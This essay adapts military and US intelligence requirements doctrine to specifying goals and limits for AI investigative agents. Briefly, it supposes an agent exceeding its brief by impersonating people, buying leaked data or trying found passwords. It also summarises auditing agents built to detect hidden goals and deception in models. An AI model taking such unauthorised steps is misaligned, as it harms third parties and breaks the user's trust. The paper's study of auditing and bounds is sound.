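# Using Intelligence Requirements Doctrine to Specify Goals for AI Investigative Agents

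## What an intelligence requirement is, and what investigative agents are asked to do

An intelligence requirement is a recorded statement of information that a decision-maker needs and someone else has to collect. Intelligence services and armed forces have developed formal methods for writing and checking these statements, and for limiting what their people may do to satisfy them. These methods may now be useful outside government, because companies sell AI systems that take a goal in ordinary words, search or run tests on their own, and return a report. The person who types the goal is in much the same position as a general briefing an intelligence staff, but usually has no training in how to do it.

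Suppose a manager tells an assistant to "look into this company". She may be choosing a supplier, pricing a takeover or wondering whether to sue, and the assistant cannot tell which from her words. They haven't settled whether a useful answer would be a credit history, a list of owners, a view on whether the founder is honest, or something else. They also haven't settled what the assistant may do to get it. Reading the published accounts is surely fine. Calling former employees under a false name, buying a leaked customer list or trying a password found online might each produce better information, but the manager would probably be horrified by all three.

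Specifying a goal means saying what would count as an answer, while bounding an investigation means limiting its subject, sources, methods, cost or duration. A request can do either without the other. "Name every shareholder who held more than a quarter of the company on 1 January" is a well-specified goal with no bounds, so it doesn't rule out illegal methods such as burgling the registered office. "Spend two hours in the public registers and see what turns up" has firm bounds but hardly any goal. A stopping rule is a condition set in advance for ending the work or going back to the person who asked. It can come from the goal or from the bounds. "Stop when you have named the owners" only works if the goal is specific, while "stop after two hours" is a bound.

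### Customers, analysts and collectors

In intelligence work, the manager would be the customer, the person or office that needs information to make a decision. The collector is the person, unit or system that obtains it, whether by reading newspapers, photographing an airfield or running an informant. The analyst works between them, interpreting the collected material and often writing the questions that go to the collector.

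Clyde Heffter's *A Fresh Look at Collection Requirements*, a once-secret article from about 1960 in the CIA's in-house journal, defines a requirement plainly as "a statement of information to be collected". Heffter had worked in clandestine collection. He remembered that just after the war, intelligence officers seldom used the word "requirement" and assumed that a good man in the field knew what to look for. By the early 1950s they had committees, priorities, forms and control numbers.

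Heffter offered his wording as provisional, and it leaves a good deal out: who wants the information, why, and with what authority. He noticed that the English word pulls in three directions. The body requires oxygen, which is a matter of need. The law requires children to go to school, which is a command. And "require" shares a root with "query" and "request", where one equal puts a question to another, who is free to turn it down. Analysts mostly think of needs, administrators of commands, and collectors prefer a request that suits what they can actually do. Heffter matched a kind of document to each sense: an inventory of needs addressed to nobody in particular, a directive from a higher level to a lower one, and a request from a customer to a collector. (He used "customer" for analysts too, whenever they were the ones asking.)

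Heffter's distinction between an inventory and an order also applies to AI systems. A user may type a loose inventory of things that it would be nice to know about a company, but submitting it starts the work, so in practice the whole list becomes an order.

### The intelligence cycle

The usual picture of how these people work together is the intelligence cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016) divides it into four stages:

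- **Direction:** deciding what to collect, planning the effort, giving orders or requests to collectors, and checking that they deliver.
- **Collection:** using sources to obtain the information and passing it to the people who will work on it.
- **Processing:** turning the information into intelligence.
- **Dissemination:** getting the result, in time and in a usable form, to those who need it.

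Analysis falls inside processing in this scheme. Accounts that give it a stage of its own count five.

Most of the thinking happens during processing. Staff log and group the reports, then give each one a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. NATO keeps the two grades separate because good sources are sometimes wrong, and a true report does not prove that its source is reliable. Analysts then pick out the significant facts, combine them into a pattern, and interpret it in light of what they already knew.

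NATO acknowledges that the intelligence cycle, drawn as a single loop in diagrams, is really many cycles running at different levels and speeds, with overlapping stages. Results are seldom conclusive, so an answer tends to create new requirements. Heffter preferred to draw the cycle as a figure 8, with the case officer, who handles sources in the field, at the crossing. The case officer receives direction from above and sends reports back up, but he also bases his own next questions on what his sources have just told him, without waiting for the customer to react.

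### What an investigative agent does in a run

An investigative agent is an AI system that plans its own searches or tests, carries them out with tools and reports what it found. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Other software lets the model run searches, open pages or execute code, and returns the results to it.

A run starts when the user supplies a written brief that gives the goal, context and limits. The agent reads the brief, drafts a plan, tries a first search or test, reads the results, revises the plan and tries again. It repeats this until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on time or cost, then writes its report.

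Research agents search documents and write reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, write a run of such an agent as a sequence

(s₁, D₁, s₂, D₂, …, sₘ, Dₘ),

where sₖ is the k-th search query and Dₖ is the set of documents that it brought back. The final answer comes after the last pair. The user writes only the question at the start; the agent composes every sₖ. It can take the words of a query from the user's question, from its own earlier queries, from the documents so far, or from what the model picked up in training. From one query to the next it may narrow the search, broaden it, move to another side of the topic or repeat itself. In the company example, s₁ might be the company's name and the word "owners". If D₁ mentions a parent firm in Cyprus, s₂ might be about the parent firm. The manager never mentioned Cyprus, and she may or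 may not care.

A different type of agent investigates another AI system. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of test models for alignment auditing, describes such auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Its agent questions a target model over several turns, using whatever tools the researchers have given it, and then predicts what the hidden behaviour is. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that Marks and colleagues built auditing agents to look for deception and hidden goals, and applied them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release. Petri, another auditing framework, uses an auditor model to test suspicions that researchers have specified. The auditor invents scenarios, holds long conversations with the target and simulates the results of the target's tool calls. This simulation limits the investigation somewhat, because a simulated tool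 call need not affect anything real.

The common measure of how much agents can do unaided is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research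 were also getting harder to measure.

METR warns that a two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. METR's standard measurements mostly use tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon for investigating a company could be quite different.

OpenAI has also tracked how its own researchers use agents in their ordinary work. By November 2026, the agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. The agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published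 that September, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

Even so, an agent can now do several hours of skilled work between human instructions, and during that time it makes every choice about what the brief meant.

### Why open-ended goals are harder to specify

METR designs its standard tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Much coding work is like this, since somebody can write tests before the work begins and the code either passes or fails them. Wen and colleagues point out that a long, open-ended report has no such pass-or-fail signal.

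Success in an open-ended investigation is hard to specify as well as to grade, because it depends partly on the facts and nobody can describe it fully until those facts are known. A manager vetting a supplier would need only a checklist if she could list in advance every fact that would put her off. But the fact she most wants to hear about is probably one she has not thought of, and she will recognise its importance only when she sees it. Users may also lack the technical vocabulary to describe what they want. Wen and colleagues describe a fundamental tension in research agents, which people use for questions they cannot easily answer themselves, but which developers build and test on the assumption that people can state those questions perfectly.

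An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Researchers planted the hidden behaviours in the *AuditBench* models, so they can score an agent against a known answer. The auditor of a new commercial model has no known answer, so a report of no hidden behaviours may mean that the model has none or that the audit missed them.

Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and no automatic check could determine whether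 the designs were useful. METR's staff considered none of them useful, though that is one organisation's opinion of one kind of work.

Even without knowing anything about the company, the manager can still say what she is deciding, by when, and what sort of thing would change her mind. She can also break the broad question into narrow ones with checkable answers, such as who owns the firm and whether anyone is suing it. Military staffs do something similar when they turn a commander's priority intelligence requirements into observable indicators, and then into specific information requirements that a collector can answer. However, a list of narrow questions may miss things she could not have anticipated.

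This is less of a problem for bounds. "Do not impersonate anyone" means the same thing whatever the investigation turns up, so the manager can write it on the first day. Her difficulty with bounds is thinking of everything she should forbid.

### Evidence from two fields

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether intelligence methods would help people who brief AI agents, and some are stronger than others. Written doctrine is good evidence of what an organisation tells its staff to do, but it does not show whether they follow it or whether it works. Laws and policies have the same weakness, though they show which limits a government thought worth making binding.

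Testimony from officers is closer to practice, but it is also personal. Heffter admitted that he knew only the clandestine side, and people who write articles about a system are often those it has frustrated. Reviews of whole programmes can correct for that by covering many users, but it is easier to count the requirements that passed through a system than to determine whether they improved anyone's decisions. Inquiries into failures can use records that outsiders rarely see to trace a single question from customer to collector and back. Because they start from cases that ended badly, they cannot show how often the same faults did no harm.

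Controlled experiments with AI agents can isolate a cause. Researchers can give the same agent a full brief and a stripped-down one and compare the results, whereas an intelligence service cannot rerun a war with a different brief. However, the experimental tasks are artificial, and the models are soon outdated. The record of agents in use covers work with real stakes, but it has no comparison group, and much of it comes from the companies that built the agents.

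Few published works apply requirements doctrine directly to AI agents, and the case for doing so rests mostly on analogy. The analogy is limited because a case officer can interpret a badly worded question using training and years of shared background, or cable headquarters to ask what it means, while an agent may start its run with little more than the brief.

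## How military manuals turn a decision into collection tasks

One of the fullest public accounts of how a staff gets from a decision to a set of questions for collectors is the U.S. Army's *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (2014), also known as ATP 2-01. Its main readers are intelligence and operations staffs, the officers who plan on a commander's behalf, in units from battalions up to corps. The commander is the customer. Without the abbreviations, the procedure runs roughly like this:

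1. The commander says what the operation is for and what success would look like.
2. The staff works out which decisions the commander will probably face along the way, and what he would need to know to make each one.
3. The staff checks, merges and ranks these requirements, together with any that other units have sent in.
4. The commander marks the most important ones as priority intelligence requirements (PIRs).
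5. The intelligence staff splits each PIR into groups of narrower questions and lists the indicators, the observable signs that would point towards or away from an answer. It then writes specific information requirements (SIRs), each narrow enough for a collector to answer at a set time and place.
6. The intelligence and operations staffs match the SIRs to collectors, working backwards from the time when each answer stops being useful.
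7. As reports arrive, the staff compares them with the requirements, deletes the requirements that no longer need work and gives the collectors something else to do.
8. When the situation throws up a new decision, the staff goes back to step 2.

In practice, staffs move back and forth through this list, and the Army lets units shorten it when they lack time. The introduction describes the manual's contents as "descriptive, not prescriptive or restrictive", although the next sentence calls the process optimal. Someone writing a brief for an AI agent tries to do the first five steps alone, usually in a couple of sentences.

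### From the commander's intent to a PIR

Commander's intent is a short statement that connects the purpose of an operation with the conditions that would count as success. The staff uses it first to decide which questions are worth asking, and later to judge whether collection is helping. It usually changes during planning, and the U.S. Army expects the collection plan to change with it.

Staffs turn the commander's intent into questions by wargaming, which means playing the plan through before anyone carries it out. The intelligence officer normally plays the enemy commander, and the U.S. Army Intelligence Center's *Combat Commanders Handbook on Intelligence* (2001) includes a checklist item on whether the officer played an uncooperative enemy. The staff marks a decision point wherever an enemy move would force their own commander to choose a response, and notes what the commander would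 need to know.

According to *Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements*, an appendix to the older Army manual FM 34-2, the staff does this for each plan under consideration. It then adds tasks from higher units and requests from lower ones, ranks the whole list and recommends the top items to the commander. Only the commander can approve a PIR. The U.S. Army's *Establishing and Prioritizing Intelligence Requirements*, an appendix to the 1992 version of the commanders' handbook, says the collection manager should not accept or propose a requirement until he fully understands the action it is meant to support.

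PIRs are part of a slightly larger list, the commander's critical information requirements. The other items are questions about the commander's own side, such as how much ammunition is left. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center advises keeping the whole list to ten items or fewer. Separating the two kinds of question helps the manager vetting a supplier, because she can answer some of hers, such as how long her own stock would last, from her firm's records without investigating anyone.

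According to the 2014 manual, critical information requirements focus on "predictable events or activities". This follows from the method, since a staff can only wargame what it can imagine. The Intelligence Center seems to have noticed the problem. It tells commanders to base most PIRs on things the enemy does or is known to do, and adds in half a sentence that they should remember how the enemy might surprise them. Open-ended investigations are often meant to find what nobody predicted, so this is probably the weakest point in the analogy with AI agents.

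### What a good PIR looks like

The Army's clearest checklist is in an appendix to the U.S. Army's *FM 34-8-2* (1998), a handbook for intelligence officers. A PIR passes if:

- it contains a single question;
- the question is about something definite, such as one event or one enemy movement;
- the answer serves one decision;
- that decision is an important one, and the commander has to make it;
- it comes with a latest time information is of value (LTIOV), the deadline after which the answer is too late.

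The handbook's example of a poor PIR is "Will the enemy attack? If so, how, when, where, and in what strength?" This is five questions, and a collector has to guess which one matters most. Collectors may also gather information the staff already has. The terrain and weather limit what the enemy can do, so a staff that has studied them can at least say where an attack could come from. Some of the five questions may not matter. If the defence can beat an attack at any hour, nobody should send a patrol to find out when it will come.

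The U.S. Army Intelligence Center pairs each of its good examples with the decision that depends on the answer. In plain words, they are:

| PIR | Decision |
|---|---|
| Will the enemy defend a certain hill from its forward slope? | Whether to open with an artillery bombardment |
| Will the enemy's reserve tank battalion reach a certain line by 16:30 on 12 July? | Committing the reserve |
| Will a certain enemy division send its main attack along a certain approach? | Committing the deep strike |
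| What size of force is defending the objective? | What to put into the main attack |

The bad examples of priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) include the fuel levels in the enemy's depots and the morale of its rear units. The Intelligence Center says the bad PIRs ask several things at once and miss the real requirement. But the fuel question asks only one thing. Its fault is more likely that no decision depends on the answer, though a commander who planned to outlast the enemy might have good reason to ask it.

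The examples in the manuals do not always follow the manuals' own rules. The 1998 handbook gives three sample questions straight after its checklist, including one about which bridges over a river are intact, and none has a deadline. The 1992 appendix does give its question about bridges a time window. In its sample mission, troops must capture one objective, have defences there by 06:00 on 29 May, and later go on to a second objective across a river they cannot ford. The window for the bridge question opens at noon on 29 May, six hours after the deadline for the defences, because the commander has more urgent questions before then.

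The Army has also changed its guidance on how many decisions a PIR may support. In 2001 the Intelligence Center told staffs to link each PIR to only one operational decision. The 2014 manual says that a critical information requirement, a category that includes PIRs, may support more than one. The stricter rule presumably exists because two decisions usually have different deadlines.

*Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements* shows how to make a vague question specific. In its example, an engineer planning a brigade's breaching equipment asks what kind of obstacles the brigade will meet at its objective. He then looks at where the enemy is likely to defend and finds four types of obstacle system it might use there. Only type C would change the equipment he normally sends, so he rewrites the requirement as "Will the enemy use type C at this objective?" Collectors can now look for the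 signature items of type C and ignore the differences between the other three.

The engineer decided what to look for by asking which answers would change what he did. Someone briefing an AI agent could try the same. A manager asking about a supplier's ownership might realise that only an owner under sanctions would stop the deal, and ask about that. But the engineer had a list of four possibilities because his army had studied how the enemy fights, whereas the manager may know nothing about the firm. If she asks only about sanctions, she may not learn that the owner is her main competitor.

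The same appendix responds to excuses for writing PIRs the easy way. One excuse is that specific questions multiply and will overload the collectors. The appendix replies that the workload stays about the same, since a PIR that combines four questions needs about as many collection tasks as four separate PIRs. Another excuse is that some subjects, such as the enemy's use of chemical weapons, matter a great deal but aren't tied to any friendly action. The appendix answers by listing actions the commander might take, including moving supply routes and sending out decontamination units. This is a fair reply for an army with a plan, but it helps less when the customer does not yet know her options.

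### The five handling steps

Some requirements come from the commander's own wargame. Higher headquarters send others down as tasks, subordinate and neighbouring units send in requests, and working groups produce more. The U.S. Army has the intelligence staff separate, record, validate, consolidate and prioritise all of these requirements.

Separating means sorting requirements by how the staff could get the answer. The staff may find it in databases that other organisations keep, which the Army calls intelligence reach. If not, they can send a request for information to the next higher headquarters or to a neighbouring unit. Every user of the system can see these requests, so someone several levels higher may answer one. If no available source or unit can fill the gap, the staff can ask a higher or neighbouring organisation to add the question to its own collection plan. Only some of the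 requirements become tasks for the unit's own collectors.

The staff then records each requirement in a log, which can be a simple spreadsheet, and tracks it until someone satisfies it, merges it with another or drops it.

To validate a requirement, the staff checks that it is necessary, feasible and complete. The commander gives the final validation by approving the order that contains the requirement.

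To decide whether a request is necessary, the staff checks whether anyone needs the information and whether the answer already exists. If the answer exists, the staff gives the requester the finished product or the address of the agency that made it. Sometimes the staff has the information in a different form, such as the data behind a population map that a unit wants, and should ask the unit whether the data would be enough. The check for an existing answer is easy to skip with an AI agent, because starting a new search takes less effort than finding out whether a colleague ran the same one last month.

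To judge feasibility, the staff asks whether the unit has a collector that can get the answer in time and in enough detail to support the decision. If it doesn't, they ask whether another headquarters does and whether the unit could reasonably expect a reply before the deadline.

A complete requirement has six entries:

- **Who** needs the result.
- **When** the activity should occur, and the latest time the commander needs to know.
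- **What** activity or indicator to look for.
- **Where** to look.
- **Why** the requirement is justified.
- **Other** instructions or information.

The list has no separate entry for what the collector must not do, so it is a better guide to specifying a goal than to setting limits on it. Prohibitions could go under "other", but the manual mostly deals with them elsewhere, by reminding commanders that military intelligence collection must comply with the law and listing the main legal sources. That may be enough for trained soldiers who work under standing rules.

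Consolidation means merging requirements for the same information. The staff normally keeps the wording of the more specific or better justified requirement. The Army warns that merging can lose the intent of the original question, and that everyone who asked must still get the answer.

The staff prioritizes requirements more by their importance to the requester than by the requester's rank, because a junior commander's question may matter more to the success of the whole mission than everything else on the list. The staff also considers how specific and well justified each requirement is, when the requester needs the answer, and whether the staff can get one. The commander then designates some of the top requirements as priority intelligence requirements (PIRs). By the Army's test, a requirement should be a PIR only if failing to answer it would endanger the mission.

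### The threat cells example, down to one SIR

The 2014 manual works through a PIR of the kind that a unit fighting insurgents might have: "What threat cells are conducting attacks that destabilize the AO?" (The AO is the area of operations, the ground that the unit is responsible for.)

The intelligence staff first splits it into groups, which mark out areas where collectors could get information. The manual gives three groups: where the cell's leaders, facilitators, technicians and agents are operating in villages X, Y and Z; where its support zones are, particularly near those villages; and where it gets active and passive support.

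The PIR is about which cells are responsible, but the questions in all three groups are about where things are. The change makes sense because collectors can watch a place more easily than they can work out who is responsible, but a staff could answer all three groups and still not know which cell planted the last bomb. A second, longer list for counterinsurgency covers more topics, with groups on money, recruitment, ideology and how members communicate.

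Indicators come next. The manual lists four for this PIR:

- Agitators, insurgents or criminal groups, or their supporters, suddenly appear in an area or leave it.
- Foot and vehicle traffic increases.
- People travel more often to remote places, or within them.
- Somebody rents flats, houses or other buildings but does not live in them.

Each of these indicators has innocent explanations. Traffic goes up before a wedding, and people rent empty houses for storage. The Army acknowledges that an indicator does not usually stand alone, and it leaves combining them to analysts who see reports from every kind of source. Collectors do not normally receive the indicators.

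As a PIR, this question would probably have failed the 1998 checklist. It asks only one thing, but it has no deadline, no obvious decision depends on it, and "destabilize" could mean almost anything. Some of the manual's other sample questions are even looser, such as "How do natural resources in the area of interest impact the economy?", which seems broad enough to be a research topic. The Army seems to relax its standards when the subject is a society rather than a tank battalion, and most requests to research agents are more like the questions about societies.

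The manual's example stops at the indicators. An SIR built on the last of them might look like this (it is an illustration, and does not come from the Army):

> Does anyone enter or leave the rented house at the north end of village Y between 22:00 on 3 June and 04:00 on 4 June? LTIOV: 06:00 on 4 June.

A patrol could answer that without knowing about the cell. The answer would be weak evidence either way, because one quiet night does not show that the house is innocent, and a visitor might be the landlord. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center allows for this when it says that each PIR generates sets of SIRs, which may answer the PIR only in part.

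### Working out the deadline

The LTIOV in the illustration comes from a subtraction. The Army defines it as the time by which the information has to be delivered for the decision-maker to have timely intelligence, and it tells staffs to allow for processing the information, passing it on and making the decision. So

LTIOV = T − (p + d + c),

where T is the time by which the commander must have decided, p is the time to process the report, d is the time to deliver the result and c is the time the commander needs to consider it.

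Suppose the commander has to decide by noon on 4 June whether to search the house that afternoon. Analysts need three hours to compare the patrol's report with everything else they have. Delivering the result takes an hour, and the commander wants two hours to think and consult. These steps take six hours, so the LTIOV is 06:00. The patrol stops watching at 04:00 and has two hours to submit its report.

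The staff continues working backwards to find when it must give the order. If the patrol needs four hours to prepare and get into position for 22:00, the order has to go out by 18:00 on 3 June. If the staff only thinks of the question at 20:00, it can't get an answer in time, even if the SIR itself is sound.

An LTIOV can also depend on an event. If the commander must decide before an enemy column reaches a bridge, the deadline depends on how fast the column advances. Operations seldom follow the timetable the staff assumed, so the U.S. Army expects staffs to keep revising these deadlines. The most important requirement is not always the most urgent, because its deadline may fall in a later phase.

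### Matching questions to collectors

Before assigning any work, the staff considers which collectors are available, what they can do, how long they can keep working, how exposed they would be and how well they have performed in the past. A drone with the right camera may still be a poor choice if people below can hear its engine and realize they are being watched. The U.S. Army advises considering a unit's own collectors first, because the commander has most control over them and they respond faster. A higher headquarters may have better collectors, but they may already be working on another unit's question.

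Three techniques help stretch the supply of collectors. In cueing, the staff uses a cheap or broad source to decide where to point a better one. A brigade might ask a human source about activity on a route 24 hours before it launches a drone, and send the drone elsewhere if the source has seen nothing and another requirement matters more. Redundancy puts several collectors of the same type on one target, which helps when each has a low chance of success, such as when the target is a radio that transmits only occasionally. Mix combines different types of collectors, which fills gaps and makes deception harder for the enemy, because a trick that fools a camera may not fool someone listening to radio traffic.

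The manual presents these steps in a slightly confusing order. One heading refers to matching resources to indicators, but the text under it describes matching them to SIRs, and the instructions for writing SIRs come later. In practice, the staff probably has to write SIRs and match them to collectors at the same time. It tailors each SIR to what the collector can detect and how quickly it can report, so it needs some idea of who will get the task before writing the SIR. Heffter's collectors also preferred requests that suited their abilities.

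Collectors can also object to a task. If the staff tells a unit to intercept a signal its equipment cannot receive, the unit reports the problem, and the staff changes the task or asks another headquarters for help. An AI research agent that cannot open a company register could tell the user instead of quietly relying on a worse source, but only if its brief or design gives it a way to do so.

How much the collector should know about the purpose is a separate matter. In 2014 the U.S. Army kept the full chart linking PIRs, indicators and SIRs as a working aid for the staff, outside the published order. But its 1998 checklist of instructions for reconnaissance units included "why to look" and what they could expect to see, as well as an item on whether they knew the commander's PIRs. A patrol that knows why it is watching a house can presumably recognise something important that the SIRs don't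 cover, and the same should be true of an AI agent.

### Checking reports and dropping questions

The staff compares each report with the task that produced it. The U.S. Army lists four things to check: whether the information answers the requirement, whether anything essential is missing, whether it arrived by the LTIOV (latest time information is of value), and whether it creates an opportunity for another collector. A report that does not answer its own requirement may still answer a different one.

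The Army expects sorting reports by task and requirement to be hard. Reports can arrive faster than the staff can sort them, and some arrive without a reference to the task they belong to. A single report may answer parts of several requirements. In circular reporting, the same piece of information arrives by different routes and can look like independent confirmation. A research agent that finds the same claim on five websites has a similar problem if all five copied it from one press release.

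The staff deletes a requirement once it has been answered or no longer matters. A collector gets a new task when it has finished the old one, the latest time information is of value (LTIOV) has passed and the staff cannot extend it, the operation moves to another part of the plan, or the situation changes unexpectedly. The staff merges and ranks new requirements as it did the old ones, so they do not automatically take priority.

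In effect, each PIR has stopping rules. Work on it ends when it is answered, when the decision no longer depends on it, or when time runs out. The commander and staff, not the collector, judge together whether the answer is good enough. A research agent, however, usually decides for itself when it has enough. A user could take back that judgement by asking to see the findings before the agent continues, but would then have to be available to review them.

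### Other manuals and newer editions

The manuals differ more in vocabulary than in method. Around 2001 the Army called the resulting instructions "specific orders and requests." According to the U.S. Army Intelligence Center, orders went to subordinate units and requests went to other or higher commands. The 2014 manual names the two separately, as orders from the operations staff and requests for information or support. NATO's 2016 doctrine also includes both orders and requests in the direction stage of its intelligence cycle.

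"Essential elements of information" are, broadly, the critical facts a commander needs about the enemy or the surroundings by a certain time. The U.S. Army removed the term from its doctrine in 2014 but noted that joint doctrine, which covers operations by several services together, still used it. Army headquarters that run a joint task force are supposed to follow the joint manuals, so an officer who moves to one could have to learn new labels for much the same work.

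The Army issued a newer edition of ATP 2-01 in August 2021 under the title *Collection Management*. Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, still treated it as current doctrine in May 2025. In the definition they report, an SIR specifies the information required, based on an indicator, within a specific time and place, and could partly or fully answer an intelligence requirement. This is very close to the 2001 wording, despite several changes of title and terminology over the two decades between them.

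Cline and colleagues are less happy that the doctrine leaves out who should do each part. They want the cell that combines reports from all sources to write the PIRs and indicators. Specialists in a single kind of collection would write the SIRs, because that takes detailed knowledge of what the equipment can do, and the collection managers would oversee the process. A user briefing an AI agent has no such specialists. The agent may well know more than she does about which databases exist, so it could reasonably draft the narrow questions while she keeps control of the decision and the deadline.

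The manuals offer little evidence that the method works. In 2014 the Army called its process optimal without comparing it with another one. The 2001 handbook says that many battles at the Army's training centres "prove" how critical successful reconnaissance is, but it gives no figures, and good reconnaissance could come from able scouts as easily as from well-written PIRs.

The warnings are more informative because they probably respond to mistakes people had made. They include "Do not ask questions that have been answered" and cautions about lost intent and reports that match no task. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also says that many intelligence officers struggle to use PIRs.

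## How law and policy limit what may be collected

The Army's validation tests don't limit how the patrol answers the question about the rented house in village Y. Soldiers could watch the door from across the road, but they could also break in, tap the tenant's phone or threaten the neighbours, any of which might tell them more. Permission to use a method has to come from elsewhere, usually a law, an executive order or a set of standing procedures. The examples that follow are American because the United States publishes many of its rules of this kind.

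### Four kinds of bound

It helps to sort the rules by what they restrict:

- **Purpose:** the reasons for which an agency may collect.
- **Subject:** the people, organisations or places it may collect on.
- **Method:** the techniques it may use.
- **Review or expiry:** the point at which somebody must look at the permission again, or at which it ends.

Lawyers do not use this scheme, and a single law often contains all four kinds of limit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes all four in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Agencies could use the section only to obtain foreign intelligence (purpose). They could target only people who were not "U.S. persons", a category that covers citizens and permanent residents, and whom they reasonably believed to be abroad (subject). They collected the intelligence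 by ordering communications companies to help (method). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, and Congress gave the section itself an end date (expiry).

Unlike Section 702, the older Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires the court to approve each target. An agency has to name or describe the target, swear to the facts behind its suspicion, say what information it wants and how long the surveillance will last, and propose rules for handling any information it collects about Americans. A judge must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The application covers many of the same points as the Army's list of who, when, what, where and why, but someone outside the agency reviews it before surveillance begins.

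A limit on why an AI agent collects information can't replace a limit on how it does so, or vice versa. If a manager tells the agent to collect information only to vet her supplier, it could still call the supplier's bank under a false name. If she only forbids false names, it could still research the founder's divorce.

### How the United States sets its intelligence priorities

The national counterpart of a commander's list of priority intelligence requirements is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranking of the topics on which American agencies should spend their effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. The rules for it are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, published as ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. (ODNI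 is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.)

The President and the national security adviser decide the top tier of intelligence priorities. Agency heads and the cabinet departments that use intelligence submit their needs. For each topic, a senior expert settles competing proposals and makes a recommendation to the Director of National Intelligence. Only the director may change a priority, and may do so on the President's or the adviser's instructions, after a routine review, or when something new comes up. In July 2022 the White House added a memorandum on how to develop the President's own intelligence priorities (Roberts, 2022, *White House Creates Process to Govern President's Intell Priorities Development*).

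Agencies attach common codes to their collection requirements so anyone can trace a requirement back to a priority. The director uses the priorities to direct tasking, settle conflicts over collectors and shape budgets. The director also reports to the President every year on how well the agencies have responded to the priorities.

Directive 204 has a good deal of influence, but it doesn't name any collection methods. An officer can learn from the ranking that she should be working on a topic, but not whether she may read anyone's email. The reviews also mostly measure whether collectors and analysts covered the important topics, so an agency could do very well in them while breaking the law.

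John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, signed the current text of Directive 204 on 7 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. The 2015 version had required officials to weigh the risks that exposure of signals intelligence would pose to foreign relations, privacy and other interests. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that Ratcliffe's version kept only the risks from exposure of the priorities themselves. It also dropped every reference to Presidential Policy Directive 28, the main limit on electronic spying at the time. An ODNI spokeswoman said that the presidential directive was still in effect and that the agencies still followed it, but someone setting priorities from Directive 204 alone would no longer have seen it mentioned.

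### From Presidential Policy Directive 28 to Executive Order 14086

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014, after National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's work, including its surveillance of allied leaders. The directive covered signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. It extended some privacy protections to foreigners, listed the purposes for which agencies could use data collected in bulk, and directed them to prefer alternatives to interception when feasible.

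The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) replaced most of Presidential Policy Directive 28 with longer, stricter rules. The U.S. government needed a new arrangement because European courts had struck down two agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, partly over American surveillance.

The order first lists twelve legitimate objectives, and an agency may collect signals intelligence only in pursuit of at least one of them. Three concern understanding foreign governments and armed forces, foreign organisations that pose a threat, and transnational threats such as climate change, disease and political instability. Eight concern protection against terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other threats. The twelfth allows collection that improves the agencies' capabilities, provided that it furthers one of the other objectives.

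A second list forbids collection for the purpose of:

- suppressing or burdening criticism, dissent or the free expression of ideas;
- suppressing or restricting legitimate privacy interests;
- suppressing or restricting the right to a lawyer;
- disadvantaging people because of their ethnicity, race, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation or religion.

The agencies also may not collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies an advantage. They may collect the same secrets to protect national security, so whether an interception is lawful here depends only on its purpose. The National Security Agency could not lawfully help the manager learn a foreign supplier's lowest price, for example.

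The Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the director's office must then assess each priority before the director presents the national framework to the President. The officer assesses whether the priority advances a legitimate objective, whether it is neither designed nor likely to lead to prohibited collection, and whether the people who set it gave appropriate consideration to everyone's privacy and civil liberties, regardless of nationality. The officer has no veto, but if the director disagrees with the assessment, the President receives both views.

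A priority that has been through this process is "validated", though the Army uses that word differently. Anyone who wants to collect against it must then satisfy two tests.

The first limit is necessity, which means officials must determine, on a reasonable assessment of all relevant factors, that a specific signals intelligence activity is necessary to advance a validated priority. They must consider less intrusive sources, including diplomats and public material, and give priority to those that are available, feasible and appropriate. "Necessary" is looser here than in ordinary English, because signals intelligence need not be the only way to get the information, and agencies may use it to check what they have learned by another route.

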